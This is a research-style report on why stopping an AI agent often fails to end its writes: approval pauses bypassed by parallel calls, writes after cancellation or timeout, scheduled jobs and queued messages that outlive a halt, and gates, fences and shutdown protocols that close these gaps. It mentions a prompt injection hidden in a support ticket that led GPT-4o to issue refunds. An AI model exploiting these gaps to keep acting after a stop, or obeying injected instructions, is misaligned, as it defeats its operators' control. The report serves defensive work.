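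The figure of 215 depends on how the test was designed. The action escaped the pause every time a model requested it together with a harmless lookup, but this was almost certain because the test workflow put the pause on one branch and the action on another. The experiment's main finding is therefore how often models group these requests, and its three tasks encouraged them to do so. Across a wider set of ten tasks, GPT-4o grouped them in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

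On ordinary tasks, models mostly make consequential calls one at a time. Khan checked 431 turns in which two models used tools on τ-bench, an independent set of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then act in sequence. None of the 71 sets of requests that included a consequential action also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o grouped two consequential actions in 9 of its 52 sets, but Claude never did.

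This habit offers limited protection because it depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent consequential steps, such as releasing software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks aren't unusual, as the reference solutions to 45 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks contain at least two consequential writes. An attacker can also make a model group a consequential write with other calls. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, and in 95 of 100 runs GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups. The refund went through during the pause in all 95.

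#### A repeated write on resuming

Some frameworks resume a paused step by running it again from the beginning. If the step emails an invoice and then asks for approval to close the account, clicking "approve" sends the invoice a second time. This happened in both versions of LangGraph, and its documentation describes the behaviour. The three other frameworks tested for this failure avoid it by keeping a record of completed work.

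The damage from repeating an action depends on the tool. Setting a renewal date to 1 March a second time changes nothing, but making a €900 payment a second time costs the firm another €900. A payment service that detects repeated requests, as the receiver in Yin's wallet system does, would prevent the second payment.

#### A write after cancellation

In Python, a tool can run in the framework's main loop or in a separate thread, which runs alongside the loop. The framework can interrupt a tool in the main loop at points where the tool is waiting for something. When the tool runs in a thread, cancelling the run usually only makes the framework stop waiting, and the thread carries on and completes its write. In the tests, the same tool could stop when cancelled in one arrangement and keep running in the other. In LangGraph.js, even the kind of tool that could be cancelled in Python completed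 its write, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt the work.

Khan found a similar dependence in Temporal, a system that companies use to keep long processes running through crashes. Temporal delivers a cancellation to a running task only when the task sends a regular signal that it is still running. A task that sent these signals stopped without writing anything, but an otherwise identical task that sent none completed its write after the caller had seen the cancellation.

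Joshi found the same problem in Crewroom, a desktop agent program he built. In three runs, he pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keystroke for interrupting a program, four seconds into a 30-second command. Each time, Crewroom immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command continued and made its change. In another three runs, he forcibly killed the whole program instead, and the command stopped each time. A forced kill doesn't always work, though. In some other agent programs he observed, a tool's process kept running after a crash and completed its work later.

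#### A write after a timeout

The frameworks varied most in how they handled time limits. The tested versions of LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan had to impose one from outside, and writes landed after the program had reported a timeout. LlamaIndex passed the test. OpenAI's software cancels some tools cleanly. If a developer sets a time limit on a tool that the software can't cancel, it rejects the setting during agent setup, which prevents a false report later.

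In Crewroom, Joshi ran a command once with a three-second limit. The program reported that the command had timed out after three seconds, but the command ran to completion and held up the agent for 45 seconds. A person or agent that trusts the report may start the command again, even though the first attempt will still succeed.

Some of these failures have also affected users. In public bug trackers, Khan found 13 reports by other people of failed stop functions: five about parallel approvals, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. None of the five reports on parallel approvals describes a write taking effect while the user was deciding, so the only evidence of that failure comes from the experiments. The lack of such reports is weak evidence of safety, because an operator may never learn that the write took effect before the rejection.

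### Cutting off the model, the server or the power

If the agent ignores its orders and the software's stop function fails, someone can still cut off the parts of the system the agent needs. The table follows Perez's list of six sites where this is possible.

| Where someone intervenes | What stops | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | new output | instructions the model has already issued | the model's provider |
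| The connections to tools and services | access through that connection | retries, other tools and other routes | the company using the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | the program on that server | a new copy started elsewhere; the model itself | the company or its cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | answers to the program's requests | the program and the tool calls it has issued | the model's provider |
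| The computer chips | access to the processors | effects already under way elsewhere | a chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | the equipment on that supply | other companies' systems | an electricity company or data centre |

The small firm controls only two or three of these sites. It can revoke the agent's passwords and shut down the program, but the model runs on another company's servers. Withdrawing a model may also affect far more people than intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

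Stopping the model may not immediately stop the program that carries out its plans. If the provider had cut off the firm's access at 14:10:01, the model could have planned nothing more, but the program would already have sent the contractor's payment request. A program with a list of 50 emails to send could send them all without calling the model again.

Revoking a password or access key is more precise because it targets a particular kind of write. The firm could revoke the key for its email service and leave the agent able to read the database. But Perez warns that a program that loses one tool may retry, switch to another or send the task through a different channel. The firm would have to revoke every key the agent could use to produce the same effect. Even then, the contractor's payment would go through unless the payment service checked the key again before moving the money.

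Shutting down the program's server would end the agent's loop and any tools running on that machine, but it might not stop the 02:00 reminders. If the agent had scheduled them on the same server, they couldn't go out while it was off, though they might on a later night if someone turned the server back on without deleting the job. If the agent had scheduled them through an outside service, they would go out as planned.

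Restarting the agent's program carries a similar risk. Many programs try to resume unfinished work after a crash, and a program that treats a deliberate stop as a crash may continue the task someone wanted to end. Joshi lists this among the faults to guard against, but notes that he believes it and has not tested it.

The six sites don't cover every case. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. Perez treats that channel as another place where someone could have intervened. Closing it would have made it harder for the agents to coordinate, but each agent could still have acted on its own.

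None of these interventions reverses an earlier change either, even in a system the firm owns. If the firm cut off the model, shut down the program's server and revoked every key, the customer's new renewal date would still be in the firm's database the next morning, and the billing software would use that date to charge the customer.

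## Can a stop block every write that has not yet taken effect?

A stop can block any write that still has to pass a gate outside the agent. The owner's click only has to set the gate to reject writes, so it doesn't have to interrupt a running tool, which many frameworks fail to do.

### How a gate handles a write

Khan built a gate called SoundGate to repair the failures he had found in the six frameworks. Suppose the firm routes its payment tool through it:

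1. The model requests a €900 payment. Before contacting the payment service, a short piece of code around the tool, called a wrapper, submits the payment to SoundGate. The submission names the run, gives a key that identifies this payment, and states whether a person must approve it.
2. SoundGate refuses the payment if someone has cancelled the run, if it has already released a write with the same run and key, or if a person has already rejected it. If none of these applies and the payment needs approval, SoundGate holds it. Otherwise it releases the payment.
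3. A person approves or rejects a held payment. SoundGate releases an approved payment only if nobody has cancelled the run in the meantime.
4. The wrapper contacts the payment service only after a release.

When the owner stops the agent, the firm's software sends SoundGate a cancel message for the run. SoundGate discards everything it was holding for that run and refuses all later submissions from it. A tool that keeps running after the framework has reported a cancellation can finish its calculations, but SoundGate will not release its writes. The message covers only the run it names, so if the agent has started another agent under a different run, the firm has to cancel that run too.

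Holding undecided writes and refusing rejected, duplicate and cancelled ones are SoundGate's four properties, one for each clause of Khan's contract.

Protection against duplicates depends on each payment having its own key, which must stay the same when a framework repeats a step. If the wrapper creates a new key for every attempt, duplicate payments go through. If it reuses one key for two invoices in the same run, SoundGate rejects the second, and the contractor goes unpaid until someone notices.

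Khan argues that if parallel branches can continue while one branch waits for approval, there are only three possibilities: the framework makes the other branches' writes wait too, some of those writes commit during the pause, or a component outside the step's own schedule admits each write. A framework could include this component, or gate, but Khan put it outside so that one gate could serve several frameworks without waiting for each to be fixed.

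### A write admitted just before the halt

A cancel message can't stop the contractor's payment if SoundGate released it at 14:10:00, because the wrapper doesn't check again before contacting the payment service. Khan acknowledges that no gate can stop a payment already on its way to an outside service.

This leaves a gap in the contract's clause on cancellation. Khan's cancellation tests don't cover a write released just before the cancellation, because the tools submitted their writes after it. SoundGate's cancel operation, as Khan describes it, doesn't wait for released writes to finish, so the firm's own software would have to delay its "stopped" message until they do, and the €900 would leave the account even with that delay.

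A different design can at least shorten the period in which a halt comes too late. In *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026), agents can only propose writes, and a central service checks each proposal against current policies and facts. If the service accepts a proposal, it records, in a single step, both its decision and an instruction to carry out the write. A separate program called a dispatcher then carries out the write. An agent's permissions may have changed during hours of work, so the central service checks them again before accepting the proposal.

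In Salas's design, a later policy change does not retract an accepted write. The remaining risk lasts as long as the dispatcher's delay, which could still be a problem if the dispatcher has a ten-minute backlog when the owner presses stop. Salas allows cancelling an accepted write as a separate decision, if the rules permit it, and the operator would need that option to clear the backlog.

Some writes also have more than one commit point. A card payment may first reserve the money and later collect it. SoundGate treats these as two writes, so a halt between them prevents the collection but leaves the money reserved.

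Once the payment service has accepted the request, only the service can still refuse it, for example with a fence like the one Zhu and Wang tested at the receiving system.

### What Khan verified

Khan proved the four properties for a model of SoundGate's decision logic, not for the program itself. One proof covers operations that happen one at a time. A separate check went through every possible order of operations for small numbers of runs and keys, about 75 million states in the largest case, and found no violation. Another proof extends the result to any number of runs and keys.

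Khan used differential testing to check that the program matches the model. He gave both the same random sequences of submissions, decisions and cancellations, and compared their answers and internal records after each operation. They never differed in 12 million operations. This puts the chance of a difference below about one in four million per operation, with 95% confidence, but only for operations like those in the test. For the smallest case, two runs with two keys each, he compared every possible operation from every possible state. A separate tool checked the program's code under every possible ordering of two competing threads.

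The checks found two real errors in SoundGate, which Khan cites against the possible objection that proving a gate enforces its own rules is trivial. In the first, an agent could resubmit a held write with the approval requirement switched off. SoundGate released the write but left the old entry in place, so a later approval released it a second time. In the second, a late rejection left a write recorded as both released and rejected.

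The proofs do not cover the programming language's standard library, the network or the disk. They also do not show that the wrappers request permission, that the person approving a write has understood it, or that anyone will ever decide on a held write. Khan did test the network interface with 180,000 malformed messages, and none produced a release.

### Results and cost

SoundGate blocked every violation that Khan had measured in the six frameworks. For CrewAI, this result covers only writes after a cancellation or timeout. It also worked with a live model outside the original LangGraph experiment. When GPT-4o ran in LlamaIndex Workflows, a write took effect during the approval pause in 121 of 300 runs without SoundGate and in none with it. In LangGraph.js, the figures were 143 of 300 and none.

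The gate also has to let legitimate work through. Khan ran 20 of τ-bench's shop tasks with immediate approval of every write, and SoundGate released all 20 writes the agent submitted. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write to tasks that took about 38 seconds. The sample is small, but a delay this short is unlikely to be an obstacle.

In a separate load test, SoundGate admitted about 12,000 writes a second while saving every decision to disk. That rate required 128 clients submitting writes at once. With a single client, the rate was 124 a second, still far above the 20 writes a second of the fast agent imagined earlier. Both measured rates come from one workstation.

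The 1.1-millisecond figure probably doesn't apply to this mode, in which a typical admission took 7 to 11 milliseconds. SoundGate can run faster by keeping its records only in memory, but a crash would then erase the record of a cancellation. When Khan killed and restarted SoundGate in the slower mode, it still refused writes from cancelled runs. An operator who relies on the gate for halts should therefore use the slower mode.

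If the gate is down, the wrappers must refuse every write. Otherwise an outage, or an attacker who caused one, would remove the protection. The drawback is that a failed gate stops every write the firm's agents attempt.

### Does every write pass through the gate?

A gate can ensure "no later writes" only if it refuses every submission after the halt, no write it admitted earlier is still pending, and every write passes through it. Khan's proofs concern the first condition, and waiting for admitted writes to finish would meet the second. The third, complete mediation, is the hardest to establish.

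If wrappers are the only safeguard, complete mediation depends on programmers wrapping every tool. If someone forgets to wrap the email tool, it sends emails without being checked, and no error appears. Khan provides a program that searches the code for unwrapped tools, but it misses calls that the code assembles while running and calls inside other companies' software.

#### Network traffic

The operating system can block network writes from tools that were never wrapped. Khan tested two methods on Linux. One puts the tools in an isolated network where they can reach only the gate, and the other makes the system refuse connections to any other address. When he repeated the repairs for all five Python frameworks in the isolated network, they still worked, and an unwrapped tool's attempt to connect elsewhere failed. A forgotten wrapper then causes a visible error instead of an unauthorised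 email.

A tool confined to reaching only the gate can't contact the payment service even after a release, so a program outside the confinement has to make the payment. Salas's dispatcher has this role. Only the outside program should have the password for the payment service.

Salas tested agents that hold such passwords themselves. All 18 writes made through the central service matched its records, but agents with direct access made eight more that bypassed it. Salas found all eight by checking the outside service's log, after they had taken effect. Salas also warns that a supposedly read-only request can disclose data that nobody can take back, so the gate has to cover some lookups too.

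#### Files, local channels and arbitrary code

An agent can also cause an outside effect without opening a network connection. Suppose the firm's billing program turns every file in a certain folder into an invoice and emails it. An agent that can write to that folder can send invoices. An agent can also trigger outside effects through shared memory or messages to other programs on the same computer.

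Khan closed these routes with a filter on system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. A test tool could write a file, open a local connection and create shared memory without the filter, but all three attempts failed once it was in place. Many tools need to write files, however. Another Linux mechanism can restrict them to one folder, but the invoices still go out if the billing program reads that folder.

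Tools that run code are harder to control from the tool boundary. When an agent runs a script, a wrapper may submit one request, and the script may then make 50 writes. *Kairos* (2026), a design for monitoring agents, makes the general point that a monitor placed where the framework starts tools covers only the actions the agent declares. Its own monitor instead controls all input and output of an isolated environment. *Agenra* (2026), an authorisation system that runs inside the agent's Python process, acknowledges that its boundary does not isolate arbitrary Python code.

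*AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls while a tool is running, so it can block one operation inside a script and allow the rest. A language model evaluates unfamiliar operations, and the system reuses its decisions for the rest of the run. To enforce a halt, an operator would have to override those saved permissions. Enforcing a halt is otherwise easier than ordinary monitoring, because the monitor can refuse every write without assessing which ones are harmful.

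Even finding every route is difficult. An early version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts a gate inside an operating system for agents, claimed that all 123 routes from an agent to the system passed through its controls. The current version withdraws that claim and reports a new count of 59 routes, of which 43 passed through a control. Six routes through system calls had no gate.

#### Several gates

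A company with many agents may run several gates, and a halt has to reach every one. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, set up eight gates that received their instructions through two relay servers. They withdrew an agent's permission, then blocked one relay from forwarding the withdrawal. The relay had already stored the message and confirmed receipt, so the withdrawal appeared to have succeeded. Of 225 writes in total, 112 were assigned to the four gates behind that relay, and those gates admitted all of them.

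The proportion reflects how the researchers divided the writes and does not measure how often such faults occur. They also tested the same fault on a live agent that could react to each result. The agent made 344 calls after the withdrawal, and 145 changes took effect. When the message reached every gate, the gates denied all 31 later calls. An operator should therefore wait for confirmation from every gate before reporting a stop. Liu and colleagues also require a check at the receiving systems that no write has arrived during a set period.

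### Faramesh: permission as a signed permit

SoundGate sends its decision to a wrapper and depends on the wrapper to follow it. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer that issues a signed permit instead. The layer first converts each proposed action into a standard form, so that differently worded requests for the same action look identical. It then permits, defers or denies the action. The executor, the program that carries out the action, must reject any request without a valid permit for exactly that action.

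A permit can expire, and an operator can revoke it before the executor uses it. This could stop some writes that SoundGate would already have released. If the owner revoked the payment's permit at 14:10:01 and the executor had not yet contacted the payment service, the executor could still refuse. Revocation does not affect completed actions. A signature alone does not show whether someone has revoked a permit, so the executor has to check a current list, or the permits have to be valid for only a very short time.

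Fatmi, who works at Faramesh Labs, tested the system on one computer. It denied or deferred all 200 requests made during timeouts or with the kill switch on. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. A typical decision took 2.2 milliseconds.

Another of Fatmi's figures is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can bypass the system. Fatmi calculates coverage from the share of attempts that were executed without a valid permit, and reports 99.93% in normal operation, which means that about seven attempts in 10,000 were executed without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests introduced deliberately in the test, but a complete gate should have refused those too. The guarantee also assumes that the control layer covers every route and that executors obey it, so Faramesh depends on complete mediation as much as SoundGate does.

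### Which of the six writes could a gate have stopped?

A gate that only refused submissions after the halt would have stopped none of the firm's six writes. Five had already committed, and the agent had requested the sixth, the payment, a second before the owner's click. If the gate also held selected writes for approval, the halt could still stop any that the owner had not yet approved.

| Write | Gate that only refuses writes after the halt | Gate that was holding the write at the halt |
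|---|---|---|
| Edit to workspace file | too late | prevents it, if the gate covers local files |
| Change to database row | too late | prevents it |
| Email to customer | too late | prevents it |
| Nightly reminder job | too late to prevent the schedule entry | prevents the schedule entry |
| Published package | too late | prevents it |
| Payment to contractor | too late, if the gate released it at 14:10:00 | prevents it |

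Holding all six would make the agent wait for a person at almost every step, so a firm would probably hold only the email, the package and the payment. The schedule entry would then already exist when the owner pressed stop. The gate could refuse the 02:00 reminders only if the scheduler also had to submit each email to it, and did so under the run that the owner had cancelled.

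## Can work already handed to other systems be closed off?

The scheduler will send payment reminders at 02:00 whether or not the agent still exists, because at 14:05 the agent gave it everything it needed. To meet "no pending effects", the firm has to close off the work at the scheduler and at every other system that accepted work from the agent before the halt.

### How carriers outlive the agent

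A carrier survives a halt because another system stores it and will act on it without further input from the agent. A queue keeps a message on disk until a program retrieves it, perhaps hours later. A scheduler creates new work each time its timer fires, so cancelling tonight's run leaves tomorrow's in place. A webhook can stay inactive for months until the relevant event triggers it.

Reservations and credentials are easier to overlook. If an agent reserves €500 of advertising space, the seller may later turn the reservation into a purchase without checking the agent's permission again. An agent can also use one access token to obtain another, and revoking the original doesn't necessarily revoke the new one. A sub-agent on another company's server can create any of these carriers, including more sub-agents.

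### Why the usual signs of a stop prove so little

An owner who stops an agent will probably look for three signs: the software reports that it has cancelled the task, the agent's process ends, and the agent's access token no longer works. Zhu and Wang show that the agent's work can continue even when all three are present. In their counterexample, a remote worker (a program that carries out tasks for others) operates under two separate authorities.

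Suppose the worker completes bookings for the advertising seller. The firm's agent uses it with the owner's permission, and the marketing manager uses it with her own. Before the halt, the agent reserves the €500 of space and puts a message in the worker's queue to complete the purchase. The owner presses stop and sees all three signs. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker buys the advertising.

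Shutting down the worker would prevent the agent's purchase, but it would also stop the marketing manager's bookings. Leaving it running for her could let the agent's purchase go through under her permission. A correct shutdown has to block the agent's purchase without affecting her bookings.

The table adapts Zhu and Wang's comparison of what each sign establishes.

| Sign | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
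|---|---|---|
| Reply to a cancellation | a server accepted the request or tried to act on it | the underlying work, its sub-tasks and any messages already sent |
| End of the process | one program has stopped | work and credentials held by other systems |
| Revoked token | the issuer no longer accepts that token | tokens derived from it, and work that a service has already accepted |
| One service has nothing outstanding | that service has closed its own work | messages on their way to it from another service |

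The protocols that connect agents to other systems provide no stronger guarantee of cancellation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI programs to outside tools, has an extension called *Tasks* for jobs that take too long to finish in one reply. Under *Tasks*, a server that receives a valid cancellation request must acknowledge it but does not have to stop the work. The task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement, and may later show as "completed" if it finished before the cancellation took effect.

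The extension also lets the client delete everything it stored about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. A client that does this may discard the task identifier, which it would need to check later whether the work finished. A firm that wants evidence of a stop should keep the identifier and keep checking the task's status. For ordinary, shorter requests, the Model Context Protocol has only an optional cancellation notice.

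A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another. pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, a documentation page for an A2A software library, warns that a cancellation may fail because the task has already finished or doesn't support it. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for an A2A cancel command, gives only one result of cancelling, which is that a developer should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. An agent that kept working without sending updates would fit that description.

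These rules are reasonable for their purpose, since no protocol can recall a task that another company's server has already finished. But the reply does not prove that the task can have no more effects.

### Zhu and Wang's shutdown protocol

Zhu and Wang propose a way to obtain such proof for one grant of authority, such as the owner's permission for the agent to act that afternoon. Their protocol works as follows:

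1. A central ledger retires the grant. In the same transaction, it fixes a list of every system that could hold work under the grant and a list of every message already sent between those systems under it. Nobody can now use the grant to create or widen a permission, but work that already has permission can continue.
2. The protocol identifies everything that depends on the retired grant: tasks, queue entries, timers, credentials and reservations.
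3. Each system installs a fence, after which it refuses any write made under the retired grant.
4. The systems account for every message on the list. Each message must have reached a known system, met a fence or passed an enforced expiry time.
5. Each system signs a report of what it found, and a separate program, the verifier, combines the reports into a verdict.

A payment service might still accept a payment between steps 1 and 3. If it does, the protocol requires the service to issue a receipt once its fence is in place, showing that it accepted the payment before then. The payment then counts as an earlier commitment, and the service must confirm that the payment can't lead to further commitments.

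#### Work that two people authorised

The protocol records which permissions are sufficient for each piece of work and which one the work is using. If either the owner's or the marketing manager's permission is enough for a booking, the booking can switch to the manager's when the owner's ends. If the booking needs both, it has to stop.

The move requires a new authorisation decision under the marketing manager's current permission, not just a changed label on the booking. It must leave the remaining operation unchanged and allow no wider effects. In the advertising example, the agent's €500 purchase could therefore continue only if her permission covered that exact purchase and the system approved it again on that basis.

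#### Messages in transit

The accounting in step 4 is necessary because two systems can both be idle while a message travels between them. Suppose the scheduler hands a reminder to the mail server and then reports that it has no work left. The mail server hasn't received the reminder yet, so it correctly reports the same. Together, the two reports would suggest that nothing more can happen, even though the reminder is still on its way.

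Every message therefore has a unique identifier. Let T be the identifiers of the messages the ledger listed when it retired the grant, Sent those that the systems report sending, and Settled those with a final outcome. The verifier requires

Sent = T = Settled,

with each identifier appearing exactly once in each. Counting the messages wouldn't be enough. If the scheduler sent messages 1 and 2, and the mail server received message 1 twice, both would report two messages although message 2 was still outstanding.

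#### Three possible verdicts

The verdict is "not quiescent" if the reports show a definite problem, such as a live job or a message with no final outcome. It is "indeterminate" if there is no known problem but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. It is "quiescent" only if the set of reports is complete and consistent. Waiting alone never changes either of the other verdicts to "quiescent", so a system that never replies can prevent that verdict indefinitely.

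Zhu and Wang prove that, under their assumptions, a "quiescent" verdict is never false. Any later write under the old grant would have to come from a new permission, surviving work or a message in transit. The ledger blocks new permissions, the systems have settled every message, and the fences reject any write from surviving work.

### What the protocol assumes and what the tests show

The proof depends on nine assumptions, and two more are needed to show that the protocol eventually reaches a positive verdict. The most demanding assumption is that the list of systems is complete. If the agent opened an account with a scheduling service that nobody listed, the protocol wouldn't request a report from that service, and the verdict could be "quiescent" while a job was still waiting there. Gates have the same difficulty with complete mediation, but here the list must also cover other companies'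 systems.

Another assumption is that every message between systems under the old grant was sent before the ledger retired it. A sub-agent on a distant server might not learn of the retirement for several seconds and might send a new message in the meantime. The simplest way to prevent this would be to register each message with the ledger before sending it, but that would slow down ordinary work and make it depend on the ledger being available.

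Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the protocol on 17 cases whose correct outcomes they had registered beforehand, and it matched all 17. The most informative cases compare three ways of stopping the same piece of work, which a separate process had scheduled before anyone intervened:

| Intervention | Runs | What happened to the late write |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | accepted in both, after the process had acknowledged the cancellation |
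| Grant retired, but no fence | 1 | accepted |
| Grant retired and fence installed | 2 | refused in both |

Because the work and its timing were the same in each case, the comparison shows that the fence caused the refusal. The fence also held in one case after a restart and in another where an older process tried to act on outdated information. Two cases with missing evidence ended as "indeterminate". A separately written program checked the records of all 17 cases and produced the same results. It also rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

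None of these tests involved a real outside service. The "writes" were harmless records in a local file, and names such as MCP and A2A only indicated the kind of system each test represented. The results show that the program follows its own rules in the cases tried, but not that any existing mail, payment or scheduling service could take part.

### What exactly has to close?

Santos-Grueiro examines real services, although the claims concern what an application's owner would accept rather than the end of all activity. The analysis follows a path with five parts:

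grant → authorisation → carrier → effect frontier → effect

For the contractor's payment, the grant is the agent's general permission to make payments, and the authorisation is its permission to make this €900 payment. The carrier is the request on its way to the payment service. The effect frontier is 14:10:03, when the payment commits, and the effect is the loss of the money.

A stop can close this path in different ways:

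- Closing future use means that nobody can obtain another authorisation from the grant.
- Closing issued work means that no existing authorisation can lead to an effect the firm would reject.
- Stopping all work means that no existing authorisation can lead to any effect.

If the firm withdraws the agent's permission to make payments at 14:10:01, it closes future use, but the €900 payment can still go through. If a fence refuses that payment while the agent keeps its permission, the firm has closed the issued work but the agent can request another payment. Santos-Grueiro says that authority has ended only when both are closed:

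closed(g) = no new authorisations from g, and every authorisation already issued from g is closed.

Neither condition requires all work to stop, so a backup the firm wants can keep running. But if the firm's policy rejects every later use of the withdrawn permission, closing issued work rules out a backup too and becomes as strict as "no pending effects".

#### Can the interface deliver what it promises?

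Santos-Grueiro's tool, EffectBound, takes a finite model of a service and determines whether any program using the service's interface could always act safely and still finish the required work. Without the second condition, a program that refused everything would count as a success.

The method treats the problem as a game against the service. It starts with the set of situations in which the work is done safely and every claim made to the user is true. It then adds each situation in which the program has an action that leads only to situations already in the set, however the service responds. It repeats this until nothing is left to add. If the set includes the situation in which the program begins, a working strategy exists. Otherwise, no strategy can work within that model, and EffectBound produces a certificate of impossibility that a separate program can check.

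The model comes from documentation, source code and experiments, and EffectBound gives no verdict if that evidence is inadequate. In a test of this safeguard, it gave no verdict for seven of the eight operations, though Santos-Grueiro doesn't treat that proportion as typical of services in general. The more serious limitation is that EffectBound can't detect a path missing from both the evidence and the model, and one analyst wrote all of the models.

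### An approval that attaches to the wrong code

One of the impossibility results concerns GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code. Suppose the firm's owner approves version h₁ of a proposed change, and the agent's program then sends GitHub a request to merge the change into the main code. If someone replaces h₁ with h₂ before the merge happens, GitHub may merge h₂, which nobody approved.

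A merge request sent through GitHub's own programming interface can include the identifier of the approved version, and GitHub then rejects the merge if the version has changed. The tested version of GitHub's MCP tool for agents had no field for that identifier. In 25 trials without the identifier, GitHub merged the changed version every time. With it, GitHub rejected all 25 changed versions and merged all 25 unchanged ones. Santos-Grueiro also ran the official MCP tool once, and it merged the changed version.

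Checking the version just before merging doesn't solve the problem, for a reason that Santos-Grueiro calls an authorization twin. Consider two situations. In one, the version stays at h₁, so the program has to merge it. In the other, someone is about to replace it with h₂, so the program must not merge. The program reads h₁ in both and therefore has to choose the same action in both:

- If it merges, it may add the unapproved version.
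- If it reads the version again, it faces the same choice afterwards.
- If it gives up, it fails to merge the approved version when it should have.

Because these are the only actions available through the tool, no program limited to it can be both safe and certain to finish. A better model, more frequent checks, or random choices wouldn't help. The proof applies only to this interface, and adding a field for the approved version makes the task possible.

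Services often have a control that the agent's tool leaves out. This problem can arise without anyone pressing stop, but it also matters for halts. Santos-Grueiro followed one important control in each of 20 operations from the service's own interface to the agent's tool. The ordinary software libraries in between kept all 20 controls. The agents' tools kept 11, weakened two, omitted two and moved five to a different point in the process. A firm may therefore need to use a service's own interface to stop work that an agent started through a tool.

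### When the queue is empty but the work continues

An empty message queue does not mean that work already handed out has stopped. Santos-Grueiro tested this in NATS, a system that passes messages between programs. He paused a program that had already received a message, then deleted the message from NATS with its purge command. The counters for stored, undelivered and unconfirmed messages were all zero, but the program still published its result in all 30 trials when it resumed.

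The counters were correct, since they describe only what NATS holds, not what another program is doing. The repair tracked work that had already left the queue and delayed the report of a completed purge until that work finished. With this change, no result appeared after the report in any of the 30 trials, and unrelated work continued as normal. The NATS maintainers told Santos-Grueiro that they intended purging to be separate from work already delivered, so users of the standard command have to do this tracking themselves.

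Withdrawing a permission can also fail to stop a request that has already passed its permission check. In Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, Santos-Grueiro paused a request after its permission check and then removed the permission. New requests failed, but the paused one still saved its data in all 30 trials. Checking the permission again later in the process prevented this every time, although a small gap remained between the second check and the save.

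### How a fence repaired Kafka

The Kafka experiment shows how much a service may have to change before it can truthfully confirm that a permission has ended. Kafka can confirm that it has deleted a permission before all its servers have applied the deletion. In all ten trials, a server that had not yet applied the deletion accepted a request under the deleted permission.

Santos-Grueiro first tried waiting until every server had applied the deletion. This prevented future use, but a request that had already passed its permission check could still add its message. The original model did not include this path.

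The repair, called Effect Fence, keeps track of requests until Kafka stores their messages. Each request records the current version of the permission when it passes the check, and holds a lease, a marker that it is still in progress, until its message is stored. To withdraw a permission, the fence does three things:

1. It closes the current version, so that no new request can obtain a lease under it.
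2. It waits for requests with existing leases to finish.
3. It reports success only when every server has applied the deletion and no old lease remains.

Santos-Grueiro tested incomplete versions of the fence to see which parts were necessary. Blocking new requests without waiting for old ones left a path open in all eight runs. So did waiting once for old requests while still admitting new ones. Pausing all requests on a server closed the path but held up unrelated work. The complete fence closed the path and let unrelated work continue.

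In 120 trials with a deliberately stalled request, the fence did not report success while that request was in progress. This is the correct behaviour, but it means a single stuck request can delay confirmation for as long as it stays stuck.

The full protection reduced messages handled per second by 18.9% with 32 senders and 15.0% with 128. These are medians from one test system, and individual results varied widely. When the servers' reports were up to date, the fence typically confirmed success 18.6 milliseconds after the deletion finished.

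The result covers simple writes under one user's permission for one stream, on a fixed set of servers. It doesn't cover Kafka's transactions or other credentials the agent might hold. The fence is a 644-line prototype and not part of Kafka, so a firm using standard Kafka doesn't have this protection. Even so, the experiment shows that a service can close off work it has already admitted without stopping everyone else's.

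### What an outside service would have to offer

The firm can't install a fence inside another company's software, so it depends on what that company provides. The table is a simplified version of the requirements Zhu and Wang set out for several kinds of carrier.

| Carrier | What the service needs to offer | What would leave the verdict uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Task given to another agent | its final status, a list of the tasks it started, and a fence where their writes take effect | a cancellation reply on its own |
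| Derived credential | confirmation that the issuer has revoked it and everything derived from it, with a limit on how long this takes to spread | an unknown derived token, or a service relying on an old permission check |
| Queued message or scheduled job | a fence against old entries, a log with no gaps, and a final outcome for each message already accepted | a forgotten timer, or a program that takes messages without checking the fence |
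| Reservation | a check before the service completes it, and a final receipt even if nothing happened | a status that doesn't show whether the purchase is complete |

A query can show which jobs exist, but someone may add another a second later unless a fence is already in place. Zhu and Wang therefore have each system install its fence before it makes its final list. A fence prevents later writes but doesn't show which writes the service accepted earlier, so the operator also needs receipts for those.

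An expiry time can replace a fence if the service enforces it with a reliable clock and the expiry also covers any work derived from the original request. Permissions that expire with a subtask use the same idea. But time limits can also remove a protection. In one of Santos-Grueiro's NATS tests, the system detected repeated messages for only half a second, so a repeat after 0.8 seconds took effect a second time.

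If a service can neither list its outstanding work nor fence it off, nobody outside can always determine whether the work is over. Zhu and Wang's proof resembles the authorization twin. It compares two versions of the service that look identical from outside. One has no work left, while the other holds a delayed task that will send an email next week. Any outside test must give the same answer for both. A test that answers "finished" is wrong about the second version, and a test that never answers "finished" can't confirm that the first has stopped.

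The correct verdict for such a service is "indeterminate", and asking it again or waiting longer won't change that. The operator may still be able to block the effect somewhere else. If the service can send email only through the firm's own mail server, a fence there stops the email. If it sends email from its own servers, the firm can't block the email this way once the service has the work.

### Closing the nightly job and the payment

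The owner has almost twelve hours after the halt before the nightly job runs at 02:00. The firm should first withdraw the agent's access to the scheduler, so that nothing can add another job, and then list and delete the jobs the agent created. If the accountant had separately asked for the same reminders, the firm could keep the job by having the scheduler approve it again under her permission.

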